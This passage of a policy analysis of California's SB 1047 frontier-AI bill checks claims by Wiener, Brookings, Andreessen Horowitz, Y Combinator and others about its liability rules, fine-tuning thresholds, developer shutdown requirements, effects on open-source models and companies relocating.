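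The July text also went beyond ordinary tort law in ways that he did not mention. It cancelled contract terms that shifted liability for a violation onto customers. It let a court hold affiliated companies jointly responsible if they had arranged their structure to escape liability. The bill also left other laws in place, so a developer could have faced private suits as well as one from the Attorney General.

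Wiener had a point that tort law allows far more people to sue, over far more models, than the bill did, but the bill still gave the state new powers. Brookings offered a better defence of the final version, arguing that tort law already required developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out what that meant for frontier models. But private plaintiffs normally can't sue for negligence until someone has been harmed, while the Attorney General could sometimes have sued earlier.

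Brookings wrote that after the August amendments a suit required critical harm that had occurred or was imminent, but the California Legislature's final text allowed suits in more cases. Fines on developers required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the harm could be far smaller than a critical harm. The Attorney General could also sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without showing harm. The July version had required harm for injunctions but not for fines.

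Mowshowitz correctly wrote in his August guide that injunctions remained available when nothing had gone wrong, though he too said that fines required critical harm. Even after concessions to industry, the final bill did not contain the limit Wiener had described on 1 July.

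## Disputed claims about startups, open source and leaving California

### Startups and academics

Wiener answered several complaints about liability by saying that the bill did not apply to startups at all. In his July letter, he wrote that it covered "only models that cost over $100 million to train". Fei-Fei Li, a critic of the bill, said it would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them predict every possible use of their models. Brookings quoted her and judged that the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill might be that it directly applied to startups, small businesses and academics.

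Y Combinator's June letter claimed that courts could easily apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm. The bill did define artificial intelligence broadly enough to include a search engine, but a developer had duties only if it trained a covered model, meaning one above both the 10^26 FLOP and $100 million thresholds. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached even the FLOP threshold. A university laboratory would have counted as a developer only above the same spending threshold as a large company.

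On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz replied that the $100 million test was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it. It cited the many startups that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the test counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, so a startup could raise twice that amount and still spend far less than $100 million on any one model. The firm was right that the bill contained no exemption for startups as such. A few very well-funded startups might have spent that much on a model, and Wiener's flat statement would have been wrong about them.

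Andreessen Horowitz's better point, that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", was correct. Under the California Legislature's 3 July print of the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP created a new covered model, whatever the computing power cost. Wiener was therefore wrong to write "only", though he mentioned the fine-tuning rule elsewhere in the same letter.

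It then overstated the bill's reach, claiming that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Brookings replied that the firm had misconstrued the definition of "developer". That was true of this claim, because a person who fine-tuned a model with less than the threshold amount was not a developer and had no developer's duties. But Brookings directed its criticism at the "regardless of training costs" sentence, which was accurate when the firm wrote it. Legislators added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning later in August, and Brookings described the amended bill.

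The firm also misapplied the fine-tuning threshold. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But it was counting the compute used to train those models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26 FLOP. The lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and according to Wiener, no covered model had been released.

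### A startup that fine-tunes

Suppose computing power costs $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million. A startup downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it in two separate projects, one using 10^24 FLOP and the other using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The last row of the table shows the larger run after computing prices have fallen by 80 percent.

| Fine-tuning run | Cost | Text of 3 July | Final text |
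|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | Startup owes nothing; original developer remains responsible for the copy | Startup owes nothing; original developer's responsibility is unclear |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | Startup owes a developer's full duties | Startup owes a developer's full duties |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, after prices fall | $8 million | Startup owes a developer's full duties | Startup owes nothing |

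Those duties for the $40 million run would have included annual audits, starting in 2028 under the July text and in 2026 under the final text. The original developer would no longer have been responsible for that copy as a derivative, but its own protocol would still have had to consider whether people could use its model to create a dangerous new model.

The uncertainty in the first row comes from an apparent drafting mistake. The California Legislature's final text added the $10 million minimum to the definition of a covered model, as intended, but also to the definition of a derivative. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $1 million was then neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it qualified another way, such as by being combined with other software. A court might well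 have rejected that reading. In any case, the original developer would have had to test how fine-tuning changed the risks of its own model.

The bill's sponsors described the change as protection for whoever did the fine-tuning. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person who used less than $10 million of computing power for fine-tuning had no obligations, and no government agency could change that figure. Only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, so a startup did not have to worry about how much fine-tuning an open model had received before the startup downloaded it.

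### Cheaper computing

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would reach more startups as technology improved. The firm compared the bill's thresholds to 1990s export controls, which restricted the sale of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone.

That objection was sound for the spring versions, which had no cost test and also covered models of similar expected performance. As computing became cheaper and training methods improved, a small company could eventually have trained a covered model.

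The $100 million test reversed the effect for models trained from scratch, but the July text had no such test for fine-tuning. If computing prices fell by 80 percent, a company could spend $80 million training a model from scratch and have no duties under the bill, while a startup that spent $6 million fine-tuning a covered model would have all the duties of a developer.

From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the fine-tuning threshold, citing evidence in the California Legislature's committee analysis that far less fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The bill did not yet have a dollar minimum to protect small companies from a much lower threshold. Andreessen Horowitz therefore had good reason on 2 August to worry about future fine-tuning. The $10 million minimum added three weeks later dealt with most of that worry.

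The bill could still have affected startups indirectly. The firm pointed out that a startup whose product was built on another company's covered model could lose access if a court ordered that model shut down.

### The "kill switch"

Y Combinator wrote that the shutdown and safety-testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Li made a similar argument about the shutdown requirement alone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run copies, and the developer cannot stop them. If the bill required developers to be able to stop every copy, they could not lawfully publish the weights of a covered model.

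In the spring version of SB 1047, "full shutdown" meant stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on computers "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined a person as almost any individual or private organisation, and nearly every computer is in somebody's possession, so read literally, the definition covered nearly every computer running the model. The sensible reading was that "a person" meant the company with the duty to shut the model down. The 5 June version replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models supplied under licences that the licensor did not grant case by case or negotiate separately, such as typical open-source licences.

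Brookings wrote that versions before the 20 June amendments had "unambiguously required developer control of the model". This overstated how clear those versions were, because the spring definition did not mention developers and the 5 June definition included computers belonging to cluster operators. The licence exemption gave open models clearer protection, although the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was hard to interpret.

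The Assembly privacy committee tried to simplify the definition and made it less clear. Its version, which entered the bill on 20 June, defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of the following":

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

The phrase "controlled by a developer" appeared only in the last item, and the licence exemption had been removed. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that developers had to be able to shut down every covered model, whether or not they controlled it.

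The definition of a derivative provided a good answer to this, because it included an *unmodified* copy of a covered model. A copy that a stranger had downloaded was therefore a derivative, and the developer only had to be able to stop derivatives it controlled. If "a covered model" also meant every downloaded copy, limiting the last item to derivatives the developer controlled would have had almost no effect on open releases. The word "any" also favoured developers, since it suggested that being able to stop just one of the three things might be enough.

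The committee had also stated its intention in the California Legislature's analysis, writing that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control". Andreessen Horowitz itself noted that courts turn to a law's purpose and legislative history when its words are ambiguous. A court that did so would probably have rejected Li's reading.

Her claim was still arguable when she made it, because a cautious company might not risk a large penalty by trusting a judge to read the definition sensibly. Wiener was wrong to say in July that the amendments had made the limit "crystal clear". In August legislators changed "a covered model" to "a covered model controlled by a developer", and "any" to "all". After that, it was false to claim that developers had to be able to shut down models they had released to the public. The final text also required developers to consider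 whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Andreessen Horowitz made two other, weaker arguments about the kill switch. It said every developer would have to install one, because nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. But since 5 June the tests for coverage had depended on computing power and its cost, which a company has to plan for before starting a very large training run. The firm also compared the kill switch to an encryption backdoor that hackers could exploit. That comparison assumes the switch would be code inside the model, but according to the committee's analysis, developers could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran the model.

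### Responsibility for modified copies

A developer that complied with the shutdown clause could still be afraid to publish its model's weights. Ball and others argued that holding developers responsible for what other people did with modified copies of their models could make open release impractical. The Chamber also complained that developers could be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control".

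Until June, the loophole Mowshowitz identified in May made this problem worse. The definition of a derivative model excluded only an "entirely independently trained" one, so the original developer remained responsible however much further training someone else did. Brookings later confirmed that the 16 May version contained the loophole.

The 5 June version of the bill fixed this by adopting the threshold Mowshowitz had suggested, 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. It also required developers who released models that others could fine-tune to provide enough information for those people to tell when they had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this meant disclosing how much computing power the original model had used, so that others could calculate the threshold.

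The committee soon replaced the percentage with the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, this cut the amount of fine-tuning needed to transfer responsibility by nearly 90 percent. That helped companies releasing very large open models but made companies that fine-tuned them responsible sooner. Legislators could not relieve both groups of responsibility without leaving some models with no responsible developer.

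The committee also closed a loophole that Mowshowitz's proposal would have left open. The old definition did not require a derivative to belong to someone else, so a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware, called the copy a derivative, and claimed to be exempt from most of the duties.

None of these changes removed the main difficulty for open models. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models also took account of the risk from derivatives. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. This was far below the fine-tuning threshold, so the stripped copy was still a derivative under the July text. The developer of an open model would therefore have had to show that it was acceptably safe even without its training to refuse dangerous requests. A company that kept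 its weights private could monitor users and cut them off.

The bill would have put more pressure on open releases than on closed ones, and Brookings accepted that it made open release harder for models with dangerous capabilities. But it would not have banned open releases. A company could still have published a covered model that posed no unreasonable risk even with its safeguards removed, and the bill did not cover models below its thresholds. The August change to a reasonable care standard eased this pressure, as did a new exclusion for harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. Brookings added that existing negligence law might already discourage the same releases, in which case the bill would have changed less than critics feared.

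Wiener claimed that the bill offered "protections for open source", pointing to a new advisory committee and a board seat for someone from the open-source community. Andreessen Horowitz replied that these gave developers no legal protection, and it was mostly right. The committee's testing guidelines were for open models that could not cause critical harm, and the tax credits it might recommend were for models the bill did not cover. The bill's real protection for open source was the limit on the shutdown duty, which the firm disputed.

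### Leaving California

Y Combinator also wrote that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", which would give AI companies a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer "doing business in California", wherever it had its headquarters, as the state's privacy laws did. A company could avoid the bill only by giving up its business in what he called the world's fifth-largest economy.

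Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the bill contained no "doing business in California" condition. The California Legislature's July text defined a developer by what it trained and did not mention its location or whether it had Californian customers. The definition of critical infrastructure did refer to harm "in the state", but that phrase limited one kind of disaster, not which companies the bill covered. The Legislature's final text has no such condition either.

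Y Combinator made its claim about the bill "as written", but the bill's text made no distinction between Californian companies and others. To reach the same conclusion, Andreessen Horowitz had to rely on a rule outside the bill, the presumption that a state's laws do not apply beyond its borders. It cited a 2020 decision that California's labour law did not cover work a non-resident employee did in another state, even though the employee sometimes worked in California.

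The presumption would probably have helped a company avoid some duties more than others. A developer that trained its model in Texas could have argued that California could not regulate the protocol it wrote before training. It would have been much harder to argue that California could not stop it from offering a dangerous model to Californians. Moving the company's offices would not have changed that, so Wiener was probably right about the practical effect of leaving, even though he misdescribed the text.

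Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden trade between states far more than it would benefit California. This could have been a serious challenge, but its success would have depended on how a court weighed the burden on trade against the disasters the bill might prevent. The firm put the benefits at "essentially nil", which the bill's supporters did not accept.

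On 21 August the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by Encina Advisors, which predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move away. Wiener was just as confident that they would not, writing that such predictions never come true. Encina noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. Both happened before the bill was introduced in 2024, so neither could have been a response to it. Whether companies would have left anyway because they disliked the state's regulations is a separate question.

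Andreessen Horowitz's most relevant example came from Europe, where Apple and Meta had said they would withhold some AI products because of EU rules. Withholding products is different from moving a headquarters, and a company trying to avoid SB 1047 might have had to withhold products from customers in California.
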